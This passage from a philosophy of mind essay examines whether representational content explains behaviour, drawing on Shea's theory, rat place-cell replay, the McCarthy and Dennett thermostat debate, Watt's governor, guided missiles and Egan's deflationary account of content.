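These conditions exclude correspondences that the animal doesn't use. For example, vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, which are found at progressively lower heights. We can define a relation between the calls that mirrors "higher than". But a vervet responds to the eagle call without comparing it with the others, so the relation between the calls represents nothing. The conditions don't exclude the co-activation of place cells if the rat's planning depends on it.

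### Three ways to store a route

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp, who also reviewed Shea's book, pointed out that the recordings fit several designs. Shea accepts her distinctions in his reply.

The simplest design is a list of pairs. Each time the rat goes from one place to another, its brain adds an entry, much like a short sentence meaning that the second place can be reached from the first. Place cells may have to fire together for the brain to add the entry, but the rat then plans by consulting the list, without using the correspondence between co-activation and nearness. Shea admits that much of the evidence about replay is consistent with this design.

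In another design, the rat plans by running chains of co-activation and uses the time each step takes as a measure of distance. This design does use the correspondence, and in the same way for every pair of cells, so Shea counts it as a structural representation. He agrees with Camp that it isn't a map, because the brain produces each chain separately. In Camp's most map-like design, activity spreads through the whole network at once, and the whole pattern represents the distances between places across much of the rat's surroundings. This design also uses the correspondence, and changing one connection can affect many routes.

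An experiment could in principle distinguish the list from the other two designs by slowing the step from one place cell to the next without changing anything else. A rat that relied on the timing of chains should then treat the two places as further apart and avoid routes between them, while a rat that consulted a list of pairs should behave as before.

### Does replay guide the rat?

Krakauer objected that there is little evidence that replay causes rats to take the routes they do. In *Awake hippocampal sharp-wave ripples support spatial memory*, however, Jadhav and colleagues (2012) interrupted the brief bursts of activity in which replay often occurs while rats were learning to alternate between the arms of a maze. The rats learned less well, although their place cells still fired in the usual places. But interrupting a burst removes everything in it, so the result doesn't show that the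 order in which the cells fired mattered.

Later evidence is mixed. *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers* (Widloski and Foster, 2022) reports that when barriers in an arena were moved, replayed routes changed to go around them, even though most place cells kept their usual locations. This would be expected if the sequences tracked which routes were open. *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice* (Gillespie and colleagues, 2021) reports that replay recorded just before rats made a choice from memory didn't match where they went next. The replay favoured places where the rats had found food before and places they hadn't visited recently, which suggests that it helps to store memories.

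Shea calls the evidence inconclusive, although he cites a study in humans that he thinks supports a role in behaviour. Stimulating place cells made animals behave as if they were elsewhere, which is strong evidence that these cells guide behaviour. But that experiment concerned the cells' correlation with places, so it doesn't show that rats plan by comparing sequences. For now, the case for content based on correlation is considerably stronger than that for content based on the map.

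The successor representation is an alternative to the map. For each place, it stores how often and how soon the animal can expect to reach every other place. An animal could combine these expectations with what it knows about food to choose where to go without running through a route. It would adjust quickly if the food moved, but it would have to learn new expectations if someone blocked a corridor. Shea argues that these expectations would still be representations in his sense because the animal computes with them to perform a task, not merely because an experimenter could decode them.

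### Krakauer's objection

Krakauer thinks that a real representation has to belong to a model that is "decoupled", meaning that it can run apart from current input. This is his main disagreement with Shea, and it doesn't depend on the rat. A rat that plans a route while sitting still would have such a model, but a system that turns each input directly into a movement would not, however cleverly it did so. Under Shea's theory, some systems of this second sort have representations, and Krakauer concludes that the theory's notion of representation is too weak to support a representational theory of thinking.

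Shea accepts that running a model offline makes an animal much more capable. But he thinks Krakauer confuses how we can tell that a system has representations with what makes it have them. Physicists needed general relativity to explain Mercury's orbit but not a cannonball's path, though the theory is true of both. In Shea's view, content explains what the planning rat does because the rat calculates with states that stand in exploitable relations to the world, and the calculation serves a task. Simpler systems that respond to current input can also fit this description.

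This is a good reply to the claim that simple systems have no representations, but it concedes much of the point about explanation, because Shea allows that content may exist where it explains little. Content explains more when internal activity is decoupled from present input. When a resting rat's place cells fire in sequence, no light or smell from the corresponding places in the maze is causing the activity. A list of links from present inputs to movements therefore leaves out how the sequence relates to the maze, and a causal account has to go back to the rat's earlier experience to supply that relation. In a reflex, the present input already connects the internal activity to the world.

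Part of the dispute is over the word "representation". In a discussion published by The Transmitter (2025), the philosopher Rosa Cao said that neuroscientists should be free to call things representations even if they have little to do with mental representations, as long as nobody equivocates between the two. Edouard Machery replied that neuroscientists do distinguish the two. Shea's claim is more ambitious than Cao's suggestion, since he thinks the same facts give content its explanatory role in both simple and decoupled systems.

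### Adapting with and without a model

Krakauer's own research shows how much a system can do without using a model. When people adapt to a rotated cursor or to prism glasses, the usual explanation is that they update a forward model, an internal process that predicts the result of a motor command, and then use it to choose better commands. The alternative is direct policy learning, in which an error changes the policy, the rule that leads from a goal to a command, without any prediction of what the new command will do.

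Both theories predict similar behaviour in ordinary adaptation experiments. In *Did we get sensorimotor adaptation wrong?*, Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2021) separated them by mirror-reversing what people saw, so that moving the hand right sent the cursor left. If the cursor ends up to the right of the target, the usual correction is to move the hand further left, but with the reversal this sends the cursor even further right. Someone choosing movements with an accurate forward model of the mirrored cursor would move the hand right instead.

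In three experiments with 47 people, the part of adaptation that happens without deliberate strategy made errors larger. The way it developed over time and varied across targets fitted direct policy learning but not learning with a forward model. The researchers accept that the brain has forward models and uses them to track the body, but deny that this kind of adaptation works by using one to plan movements.

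Shea calls the experiments impressive but doesn't think they count against representation, because learning a policy also involves computing with internal states, including one that carries information about the error. He therefore treats model-based and model-free control as different uses of representations. The mirror result also doesn't fit well with the idea that misrepresentation explains failure. The system may correctly register that the cursor is too far right and still increase the error, because its rule for correcting errors doesn't suit the mirror. Explaining the failure therefore requires knowing the rule as well as the content.

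### Processes open to revision

Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, argues instead that content is indispensable only in processes he calls isotropic, whose results any of the system's information could in principle revise. A detective's view of who committed a crime is an example, since a train timetable or a fact about poisons might change it. Encapsulated processes use only a limited range of information, and Knoll argues that we can explain many of them, including early stages of perception, as computation without content.

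His reason is that a state in an encapsulated process has fairly fixed causes and effects, so a scientist can identify it by its place in the computation, whereas in an isotropic process new information can change both what leads to a state and what follows from it. The detective may come to suspect the butler for entirely different reasons and act on the suspicion in entirely different ways, but it is the same suspicion because it is about the butler's guilt. Knoll thinks that content allows us to identify such states and to generalise about what they would do in other circumstances. He concludes only that explanations of encapsulated processes can do without content, not that the states in them lack it.

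On this view, content would add much less to explanations of Shea's favourite examples than he thinks. People who take off prism glasses know they have taken them off but still point to the wrong side for a while, so the process that guides the hand cannot use at least some of what they know. Knoll could explain that process as a computation on signals and commands. A rat that sees someone put food in a new place and plans a route there uses a wider range of information, but its planning is still far from able to use whatever the rat might learn.

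Knoll is right that openness makes content harder to replace. But his argument about identifying states doesn't rule out the benefit of bridging, because a process can be unaffected by almost everything an animal knows and still respond to the same distal condition through several senses.

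## Thermostats, governors and missiles

Engineers can add a sensor to a device without changing the rest of it, which no one can do as neatly with a rat. A series of devices can therefore show how much more content explains as a system becomes more robust and more complex inside. Every device below was designed for a purpose, so they all get their functions from the same source, and that source can't be why content explains more in some of them than in others.

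### A thermostat with one sensor

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) argued that even a thermostat can have beliefs. His thermostat turns the heating on when the room is a degree below the temperature on the dial, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heating as it is. McCarthy credited it with three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and with the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, whether about the weather or about whether the heating is on.

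Suppose the dial is set to 20 °C and the sensor is a metal strip that bends as it cools. These are the two explanations of what happens on a cold evening.

| Causal explanation | Representational explanation |
|---|---|
| The room cools to 19 °C | The room gets too cold |
| The strip bends and closes a switch | The thermostat comes to believe that the room is too cold |
| The boiler comes on | The thermostat acts on its goal |
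| The room warms to 21 °C, and the strip straightens and opens the switch | The thermostat comes to believe that the room is too hot, and stops the heating |

The steps correspond one to one, as they did for the rifle, and they still do when something goes wrong. In a later note, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy suggests telling a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. That explanation works well for a child who knows nothing about the strip, but anyone who knows about the strip can already predict that a candle will straighten it.

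McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to attribute beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought doing so was sloppy. But he saw a modest benefit in it, because the same three beliefs fit all thermostats, however they measure temperature. This is true, but "it turns the heating on when the room is cold" also fits all of them and doesn't mention beliefs.

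He also described a fault in his own house, where the upstairs rooms were too hot. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. In fact a valve had stuck, so the system could not stop the hot water. Describing the thermostats as having beliefs helped him list the possible faults, but a plumber could have made the same list by asking which of the three parts had broken.

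*Agents and Devices* (2018) discusses Daniel Dennett's treatment of the same example and places the thermostat on a "knife edge". It compares two descriptions of the thermostat. The first is a rule for a reactive device: if the temperature is below the setting, start heating. The second is an agent's goal of keeping the temperature close to the setting. Neither is noticeably simpler, so simplicity gives us no reason to prefer the goal.

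In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle dismissed as absurd McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs. He held that the study of the mind starts from such facts as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that a theory that denies this is false. He acknowledged that he was asserting this without argument, but said it matters because a science of the mind should tell us how minds differ from thermostats and livers, which it can't do if thermostats have beliefs in the same sense as people.

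McCarthy replied that he didn't ascribe beliefs to every machine, and compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. We wouldn't need a number system if we only counted sets with no members or one, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse. The comparison gives a theorist a reason to include trivial cases, but it also implies that the theory adds nothing to the explanation of them.

Searle meant beliefs in the full sense, which can be anxious, dogmatic or superstitious. Shea's theory concerns simpler, subpersonal states, so a thermostat could have content in Shea's sense without having beliefs in Searle's. But the one-sensor thermostat seems to have no content on Shea's theory, because it responds to only one input.

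### Adding sensors

Dennett calls McCarthy's way of describing the thermostat the intentional stance. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) explains that when we take this stance, we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. He contrasts this with the physical stance, in which we predict behaviour from the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which we assume that a thing will work as designed. We take the design stance when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set, without knowing whether it has springs or chips inside.

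We can apply the intentional stance to anything, including the lectern in Dennett's lecture room. If we say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, we correctly predict that it will stay where it is. But we already knew it would, and we chose the belief and desire to fit, so the stance added no predictive power.

Dennett thinks a thermostat is a slightly better candidate for having beliefs than a lectern, but that even "the room is too cold" is too specific a belief to attribute to it. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to different equipment. Nothing inside it is specifically about heat, so at most it believes that some unspecified thing is too much one way or the other. Recent attempts to formalise the intentional stance mathematically start from a similar observation.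 *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) aims to explain in what sense even a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent, without deciding whether it is one. Its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), treats the stance as optional and holds that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent.

Dennett then improves the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, an ear to hear people say how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He lets it choose its fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device less suitable for any other job. A controller that looks for shivering people and orders heating oil would be no use on a train, so its states are much more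 definitely about the warmth of a room. Dennett insists that there is "no magic moment" at which the simple thermostat turns into something that really represents the world. A few years later, McCarthy planned a magazine article around the same progression. The main idea of his *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (1983) is to elaborate a thermostat until it is hard to describe without mental terms.

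The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who mostly agrees with Dennett, thinks we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when this unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, calls this the unity condition. He imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so we need to mention only the chemical and the movement. An animal that gets food in many ways, after many kinds of stimulus, is different, because the episodes share only the fact that there was food to be had and the animal did something likely to get it. Bennett accepts that unity comes in degrees, but says that some things have too little of it to qualify, and he thinks thermostats are among them.

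Bennett's condition is close to Shea's idea of bridging, and it picks out one of two effects that Dennett's improvements combine. Adding sensors makes a state's content more specific and also gives the state more to unify, but a device's states could have specific content without having much to unify. A thermostat whose only sensor is a camera that detects shivering could hardly control a train, so the content of its states would be quite specific. But it would have only one kind of input, and "it turns on the heating when it sees shivering" would explain everything it does.

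### A thermostat with two sensors

Shea's thermostat is much more modest than Dennett's. It has one sensor that detects sunlight and another that detects thermal expansion, and it can adjust a radiator valve or open an air vent to the outside. Because it predicts the warming effect of the sun, it keeps the room's temperature slightly steadier than an ordinary thermostat does.

For instance, the thermostat might add 2 degrees to its temperature reading when the sun is strong, and compare the total with a target of 20. If the reading is 19 on a sunny morning, the total is 21, so the thermostat closes the radiator valve and opens the vent before the room gets too warm. The total depends on both sensors and controls both ways of cooling the room. Keeping the temperature constant is arguably a robust outcome, a designer intended it, and the device achieves it using states that correlate with conditions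 in and around the room. On Shea's theory, the thermostat therefore has content.

Yet Shea says that this content gives us little or no explanatory benefit. This makes sense because the content unifies only four histories, from two sensors and two ways of cooling the room, whereas the squirrel's unified twelve. A wiring diagram also has only four links, two into the shared total and two out of it, so an engineer can take in the whole device at a glance.

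Describing the thermostat's errors as misrepresentations doesn't add much to the explanation either. If someone leaves a bright lamp beside the sunlight sensor all night, the total will be 2 degrees too high, and the room will settle at 18 instead of 20. Anyone who knows that the thermostat adds 2 degrees for light can work this out with one subtraction, without saying that it misrepresents how warm the room is going to be.

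### The Watt governor

James Watt's centrifugal governor keeps a steam engine running at a constant speed. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball on the end. As the spindle turns faster, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

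In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor to argue that a system can regulate something skilfully without representing it, and that minds may work the same way. He contrasted it with an imagined computational governor that would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to adjust the valve, adjust it and start again. William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* that the angle of the arms in Watt's governor does represent the engine's speed.

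Their disagreement is easier to follow with some figures. If we ignore friction and treat the arms as weightless rods of length *l*, a spindle turning steadily at ω radians per second holds them at an angle θ from the vertical, where

cos θ = *g* / *l*ω²

With arms half a metre long and *g* rounded to 10, the angle is about 37 degrees at 48 turns a minute and about 56 degrees at 57 turns a minute. Someone who knew the angle could therefore calculate the speed, provided it was steady and within this range.

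Van Gelder pointed out that the correlation is imperfect because the arms take time to move. If the engine suddenly went from 48 turns a minute to 57, the arms would still be near 37 degrees for a moment, and the linkage would be setting the valve by that angle. Bechtel answers that a representation can be late, and therefore partly wrong, and still be a representation. Van Gelder also argued that correlation is never enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, but adds that the governor uses this correlation, since Watt built it so that the valve would respond to the angle as an indicator of speed.

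Van Gelder thought the deepest reason to deny that the governor's arm angle represents engine speed was that the two continually determine each other. He considered this relationship too subtle to be described as representation. Bechtel sees no conflict, because a state can stand in for something while also helping to change it. When a person steers a bicycle, for example, their perception of the handlebars' position helps to change that position.

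Van Gelder also argued that the content doesn't help to explain anything, and none of these replies shows that it does. He observed that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel answers that they describe representations without using the word. The engine, the arms and the valve work on different physical principles, and the speed of a flywheel can't open a valve directly. To understand the device, he says, we have to see that the arms put information about the speed into a form that the valve can use.

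But the causal account already includes all of this, since it includes how the engine's speed determines the angle of the arms and how the angle determines the opening of the valve. Suppose the connection between the flywheel and the spindle slips, so that the spindle slows and the arms drop while the engine is running fast. In Bechtel's terms, the arms misrepresent the engine as slow and the valve lets in more steam. We can predict the extra steam from the drop in the arms without calling it a misrepresentation. Watt's reason for including the arms explains why they are there, as natural selection explains the bacterium's magnetic crystals, but it doesn't help us predict what the engine will do.

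Anthony Chemero's *Anti-representationalism and the dynamical stance* (2000) distinguishes an ontological form of anti-representationalism, that cognitive systems contain no representations, from an epistemological one, that explanations of them need not mention representations. Chemero gives reasons to think that the ontological form is false. Bechtel could be right that the governor's arms represent speed, and van Gelder could also be right that explaining the governor doesn't require saying so. On Shea's theory, which is stricter than Bechtel's definition, the governor would probably have no content, because spindle speed is its only input.

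Van Gelder's computational governor would have more internal steps, using one number for the actual speed and another for the desired speed. It would be easier to assign contents to these numbers than to a pair of swinging arms. But if the governor measured only the speed and moved only the valve, there would still be no variety of inputs and outputs for those contents to unify. Extra internal steps add little to what content explains unless the device also uses them to deal with more kinds of situation.

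### Missiles

A simple homing missile might have one heat sensor and steer towards the hottest thing in front of it. We could describe it as representing where an aircraft is, but it will follow a burning flare if the crew drop one, as we would expect from knowing that it steers towards heat. Chasing a moving aircraft looks more impressive than switching on a boiler, but it is much like the plant's following the sun, which Shea doesn't count as robust behaviour.

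Shea puts a sophisticated computer-guided missile at the other end of the series. Its internal processing is complex, and it reaches its target very robustly. He thinks we may in practice need to describe such a device in representational terms to explain its behaviour. Suppose it has a heat sensor, radar and a camera, combines their signals into one estimate of the target's position and speed, and uses the estimate to choose among many ways to steer. If wind blows it off course, it works out a new path. If it loses sight of the target, it updates the estimate from the last known speed.

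Suppose a target is moving in a straight line at 20 metres per second and is at the 100-metre mark when it goes behind a cloud. Three seconds later it is at 160 metres. If the missile has estimated the speed at 15 metres per second, it will calculate that the target is at 145 metres and arrive 15 metres behind it. The same error could have come from any of the three sensors, and the missile would miss by the same distance whatever path it took and however often the wind disturbed it. Saying that the missile misrepresented the target's speed explains the miss in all these flights. A causal account has to trace each flight separately or describe how the internal estimate relates to the target's real speed, which is very close to stating the estimate's content.

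While the cloud hides the target, the missile steers for three seconds without any signal from it, which no thermostat in the series does. A resting rat may similarly plan a route through places it can't see.

| Device | Robustness | Internal complexity | Source of function | Content on Shea's theory | Gain from content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | None: one input, one output | A chain of moving parts | Design | No | None |
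| One-sensor thermostat | Very low: one input, one output | One switch | Design | Probably not | None, once someone knows the mechanism |
| Watt governor | Low: one input, but it copes with changes in load and steam pressure | Continuous feedback | Design | Probably not | None or almost none |
| Simple homing missile | Low: one input, but it follows a moving target | One signal controls steering | Design | Probably not | None or almost none |
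| Two-sensor thermostat | Modest: two inputs, two outputs | One shared state | Design | Yes | Very little |
| Computer-guided missile | High: several sensors, many paths, recovery from disturbances | Estimates that it combines, updates and uses without current input | Design | Yes | Large |

Shea warns that when a function comes only from design, the resulting content may be less useful, depending on how much robustness and complexity the designer has built in. The missile suggests that robustness and complexity matter more than whether the function comes only from design. We can't infer from its design whether the missile will benefit from reaching its target, and a missile that hits its target doesn't survive to do it again. Yet content explains far more about the missile's flight than about the thermostat's behaviour. As with the rat that stimulated its own brain, the source of the function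 seems to matter little when we explain a particular piece of behaviour.

### Content that nobody needs

The two-sensor thermostat has representational content, but we don't need to mention that content to explain its behaviour. Shea defends this view with his comparison to relativity and the cannonball, and he adds a biological example. If birds eat the pale moths in a forest with dark tree trunks, we can explain why most of the moths are dark by citing the birds, without mentioning the natural selection that is taking place. In Shea's words, representations "are not posited, they are discovered".

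We can explain why there are more dark moths now by citing the birds, without mentioning natural selection. But if moths inherit their colour, selection lets us predict that the next generation will tend to be darker, which we couldn't conclude from this year's predation alone. For the comparison with the thermostat to work, there should likewise be some question about the thermostat that its content helps to answer.

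Knowing what the total shared by a thermostat's sensors represents adds almost nothing to an explanation of what the thermostat does now, but it can help an engineer extend the device. Suppose she wants to add a third sensor that detects how many people are in the room, because people give off heat. If she knows that the total stands for how warm the room is going to be, she knows where to connect the new sensor and that she should convert its signal into degrees.

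Calling the thermostat's states representations also doesn't require us to suppose that the thermostat contains anything further. An engineer who knows about the sensors, the shared total and the purpose of the device already knows everything that Shea's theory requires for content. By applying the term, she learns that the thermostat belongs to the same category as the computer-guided missile, and the category is worth having because of the missile.

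But a more liberal philosopher can say the same about simpler systems. Artiga could argue that the magnetosome has content, that nobody needs to mention it, and that it belongs to a category worth having because of other animals. Shea can't answer that the magnetosome's content would explain nothing, since the thermostat's explains hardly anything. He has to say that the thermostat has a simple version of the features that make content useful in the missile, including a state that bridges several inputs, and that the magnetosome has no such state. This is a reasonable boundary, but crossing it makes little difference to what content explains, as with the flower that gains a second cue.

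### Whether a faster calculator would need content

"Practically indispensable" could mean only that we are too slow to manage without representational content. McCarthy held a similar view about computer programs. He said that someone with a complete listing of a program might still be unable to observe its current state, and that a full simulation might be a billion times too slow to be useful. He concluded that all our reasons for ascribing beliefs come from limits on what we can find out, predict and generalise.

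One of his reasons doesn't fit this conclusion very well. He said that ascribing beliefs to a program may let us derive general statements about it that no finite number of simulations would give us. A faster computer could run more simulations, but still only a finite number.

Dennett's point about real patterns also applies to beings who calculate much faster than we do. In a thought experiment he credits to Robert Nozick, Martians can predict everything we do from the movements of particles. They understand our workings as fully as an engineer understands a thermostat's. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But Dennett thinks they have missed a real pattern if they don't see that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. Whether the intentional stance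 would succeed is an objective fact, even though we can choose whether to adopt it.

Bennett distinguishes two justifications for explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. The first is that we often don't know the chemical explanation and have to make do with what we know. The second is that beliefs and desires unify cases that chemical explanations would leave separate. The second justification would still hold for a Martian who could calculate the chemical explanations quickly, even though the first would not.

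A Martian could therefore predict any flight of the computer-guided missile without thinking about what the missile represents. But to find what all the misses by 15 metres had in common, the Martian would have to compare the missile's internal estimate of the target's speed with the actual speed. We would have to do the same, however quickly we or the Martian could calculate.

Being hard to describe mechanically is therefore a poor test of whether content explains anything. McCarthy considered illustrating his magazine article with a Rube Goldberg thermostat, an absurdly complicated machine for a simple task. In such a thermostat, a cold metal strip might release a marble, which tips a bucket, which wakes a parrot, and so on through a hundred steps until the boiler comes on. Saying "it thinks the room is too cold" would spare us from describing all those steps, but so would "it turns on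 the heating when the strip gets cold", which is just as short and covers exactly the same cases. Talk of content would shorten the description without unifying anything. The same is true of AlphaGo's policy network, which chooses moves in the game of go. *Agents and Devices* notes that describing the network mechanically would mean listing a great many apparently arbitrary weights, while it is very simple to say that it wants to win. The length of that list doesn't show whether the network's internal states represent anything about the game.

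### Whether the content belongs to the device

Searle suggests instead that we say an automatic door "knows" when to open because tools are extensions of our own purposes. On his view such talk is a metaphor, and the only real meaning is ours. If the missile's function depends on what its designer intended, its content might also derive from the designer.

Imagine two missiles that are identical except for their cargo. The first carries an explosive, and its designer wants it to hit an aircraft. The second carries a camera of the same shape and weight, and its designer wants it to pass 15 metres behind the aircraft and take photographs. Both guidance systems underestimate the aircraft's speed in the same way, and both missiles pass 15 metres behind it. The first has failed and the second has succeeded, only because their designers intended different things.

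Once a designer has built a device, she doesn't control whether a state in it correlates with what she intended it to represent, or whether the device uses that correlation. Suppose an engineer intends a state in a thermostat to represent temperature but connects it to a humidity sensor by mistake. Her intention doesn't make the state correlate with temperature, and the thermostat won't keep the room warm by using it.

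On Dennett's view, as Bennett describes it, a machine has beliefs and desires only because of what its owners want it for, and an animal has them only because of what natural selection favoured its features for. Dennett would therefore not see dependence on a designer as a special weakness of machines. Bennett rejects both claims. He thinks beliefs and desires depend on how an animal behaves, or would behave, across possible surroundings, and he objects that people attributed beliefs to one another for centuries before anyone had thought of evolution. This objection is weak, since people also talked about water for centuries before anyone knew what it was made of. But the missiles give his positive view some support, because we could predict their flights without knowing what their designers wanted.

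A designer's intentions may also matter less for ordinary thermostats than for newly invented ones. Manufacturers continue to make models that hold rooms at the right temperature, partly because customers buy those and return the ones that don't, so the models' past success helps to explain why there are more of them. This resembles selection, which in Shea's account includes the cultural spread of traits, and it would give a mass-produced thermostat a function that no longer depended on anyone's intentions. A prototype missile that has never flown can get its function only from its designer's intentions, although content explains far more of its behaviour than of a thermostat's.

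## Is content part of the explanation or only a convenient description?

An engineer could explain why the computer-guided missile misses by 15 metres without saying that it represents anything. The missile steers by an internal estimate that usually matches the target's speed, but on these flights the estimate was too low. Frances Egan thinks neuroscientists could explain what brains do in the same way. She argues this in *Content is pragmatic* (2020), a critical notice of Shea's book, and in her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025).

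Egan thinks that brains contain vehicles, the states that neuroscientists call representations, and that these are as real as genes and cause behaviour. But she denies that they have contents independently of anyone's purposes. In her view, a scientist who says that a cell represents an edge is adding a gloss to a theory that already explains what the cell does.

### The adder and the edge detector

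Egan's simplest example in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* is a device that adds. Suppose it takes in two voltages and produces a third, so that 2.03 and 2.96 volts produce 5.01. To see that it is adding, we need two mappings. The first groups the device's physical states into types, so that all voltages close to 2 count as the same type. The second assigns a number to each type. The device computes addition if, for any two numbers *n* and *m*, inputs that map to *n* and *m* cause an output that maps to *n* + *m*.

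The types of state are the vehicles, and Egan calls the numbers their mathematical contents. The numbers are not about anything in the device's surroundings, so the same adder could count sheep or money.

Her main example from the brain is the edge detector described by the vision scientist David Marr. An early stage of vision takes in the brightness at each point of an image and computes a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian. This amounts to blurring the image slightly, to get rid of noise, and then finding where the brightness changes most steeply. Suppose the brightness along one line of the blurred image is

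10, 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50, 50.

The steps from each point to the next are 0, 0, 10, 20, 10, 0 and 0. The differences between successive steps are 0, 10, 10, −10, −10 and 0. These switch from positive to negative in the middle of the steepest rise, which is often where one object ends and another begins.

The mathematical contents here are amounts of brightness and rates of change. "There is an edge here" is what Egan calls a cognitive content, because it concerns something in the world that matters to seeing, the ability scientists want to explain. A circuit that did the same calculation on signals from an ear would have the same mathematical contents, but nobody would say it represented the edges of objects.

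Mathematical content is thin. Egan compares it to measurement. We can assign the number seven to an object that weighs seven grams, but the object doesn't represent the number. Orlandi (2026), reviewing Egan's book in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, reasonably wonders whether such a mapping should be called content at all. This matters little to Egan's argument, which is about cognitive content, and from here on I use "content" to mean cognitive content.

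### The argument

Heemskerk, who rejects Egan's conclusion, sets out her argument roughly as follows:

1. Content explains an ability only if it belongs to the "theory proper", the part of a scientific theory that is enough to explain the ability.
2. Content belongs to the theory proper only if it is essential to the states that have it and a natural relation determines what it is.
3. Content is not essential to these states.
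4. No natural relation determines what it is.
5. So content does not explain the ability.

For Egan, the theory proper specifies the mathematical function that the system computes and describes the structures and algorithms that compute it. It also has an ecological component, which consists of facts about the system's normal surroundings, above all which internal states reliably go with which conditions in the world. In vision, one such fact is that sharp changes in brightness usually occur at the boundaries of objects, which is why an animal that computes Marr's function can find those boundaries.

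The gloss connects the mathematics to the ability scientists set out to explain, which they usually describe from the start as seeing or knowing where something is. It helps them keep track of what is happening inside the system, and it lets them call some runs of a process accurate and others mistaken. It can also stand in for a mechanism that nobody has yet found. A vision scientist can say that something in the brain represents edges before she knows what that thing is or how it works.

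Premise 3 depends on what "essential" means. Egan's *How to think about mental content* defines a state's content as essential if the state would be of a different type with another content or none. Marr's circuit would compute the same function in an ear, so by this test its content isn't essential.

Orlandi objects that this begs the question. An aneroid barometer, which measures air pressure, can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge. If what an instrument measures partly determines what kind of instrument it is, then the altimeter and the gauge are different kinds of instrument, even if their insides are identical. Similarly, a realist about content can say that the circuit in the ear and the one in the eye contain different types of state.

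A property also probably does not have to be essential to explain something. A key opens a door because it fits the lock. The key would have the same shape if the locksmith had installed a different lock, but the fact that it fits this one still explains why the door opened. Egan could fairly answer that the shapes of the key and the lock explain this completely, and that "it fits" only summarises them. But that would be a different objection, namely that other facts can replace content in the explanation, whether or not content is essential.

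### What the frog's eye tells the frog

Egan supports premise 4 with a case that philosophers have argued about for decades. A frog flicks out its tongue when a certain state occurs in its visual system. In the frog's normal habitat, this state correlates with flies, with frog food, and with small dark moving things. If an experimenter flicks a pellet past the frog, the frog will snap at it. If the state means "fly" or "food", the frog has misrepresented the pellet, but if it means "small dark moving thing", the frog has represented the pellet correctly even though it got no food.

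On Shea's theory, the state represents the condition whose correlation with it directly explains the frog's success. If we explain why the frog got a meal by saying that there was a small dark thing in front of it, we have to add that most small dark things in the area are food. We don't have to add anything if we say that there was a nutritious flying object, so Shea calls that explanation unmediated and concludes that this is what the state represents.

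Egan objects that all three correlations are equally objective and that the frog exploits them equally. The explanation that mentions food seems more direct only because we have already described the frog's task as getting food. A natural relation between a frog and its surroundings can't depend on any preference we have for simple, transparent explanations.

Shea replied that "unmediated" describes the causes that stabilised the behaviour, not how easy an explanation is to follow. A fly's being black doesn't nourish the frog. Similarly, he says, an object's mass tips a set of scales, even though its volume may correlate with its mass. He also considers a rat that sets off for food from a place where there happens to be a black dot on the floor. The route gets the rat to the food because of where the rat is, not because of the dot. He admits that his rule may not decide between "fly" and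 "flying nutritious object".

This reply overlooks that the fly's dark colour does help to feed the frog, which wouldn't have snapped at a fly it couldn't see. To exclude the colour from the state's content, Shea has to separate why the state occurred, which the colour helps explain, from why snapping then benefited the frog, which the food explains. He does separate these questions, since he says his test isn't about how internal states come to correlate with the world. Both questions have objective answers, and his theory always uses the second to settle the content of a state that directly guides behaviour, so the theorist doesn't choose the content in each case to suit her interests.

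But Egan is right that the content Shea arrives at is the best one for only some purposes. She suggests that a scientist who wants to explain the frog's place in its environment might say "fly", while one who wants to know how its visual system works might prefer "small dark moving thing". The same is true of toads. The philosopher Karen Neander argues that T5-2 cells in the toad's brain represent a moving wormlike stimulus, because that is what makes them respond. A researcher who wants to predict which cardboard cutouts a toad will strike needs Neander's description rather than "toad food", since none of the cutouts are food.

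Orlandi doesn't think this kind of indeterminacy supports Egan's conclusion. We may be unable to say exactly what the toad's neurons represent, but it doesn't follow that they represent nothing or that their content depends on our interests. Nobody can say exactly where a mountain ends either, but mountains don't depend on our interests. Indeterminacy therefore gives us a reason to expect contents to be somewhat vague, but that isn't enough to support premise 4.

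### "Correlates with" and "represents"

Egan's other objection would apply even if every state had one precise content. She agrees with Shea that a purely factorised explanation would miss the patterns that bridging involves. But she thinks we can describe these patterns by citing the vehicle and its correlation with the distal condition, and that saying the vehicle represents this condition adds nothing essential.

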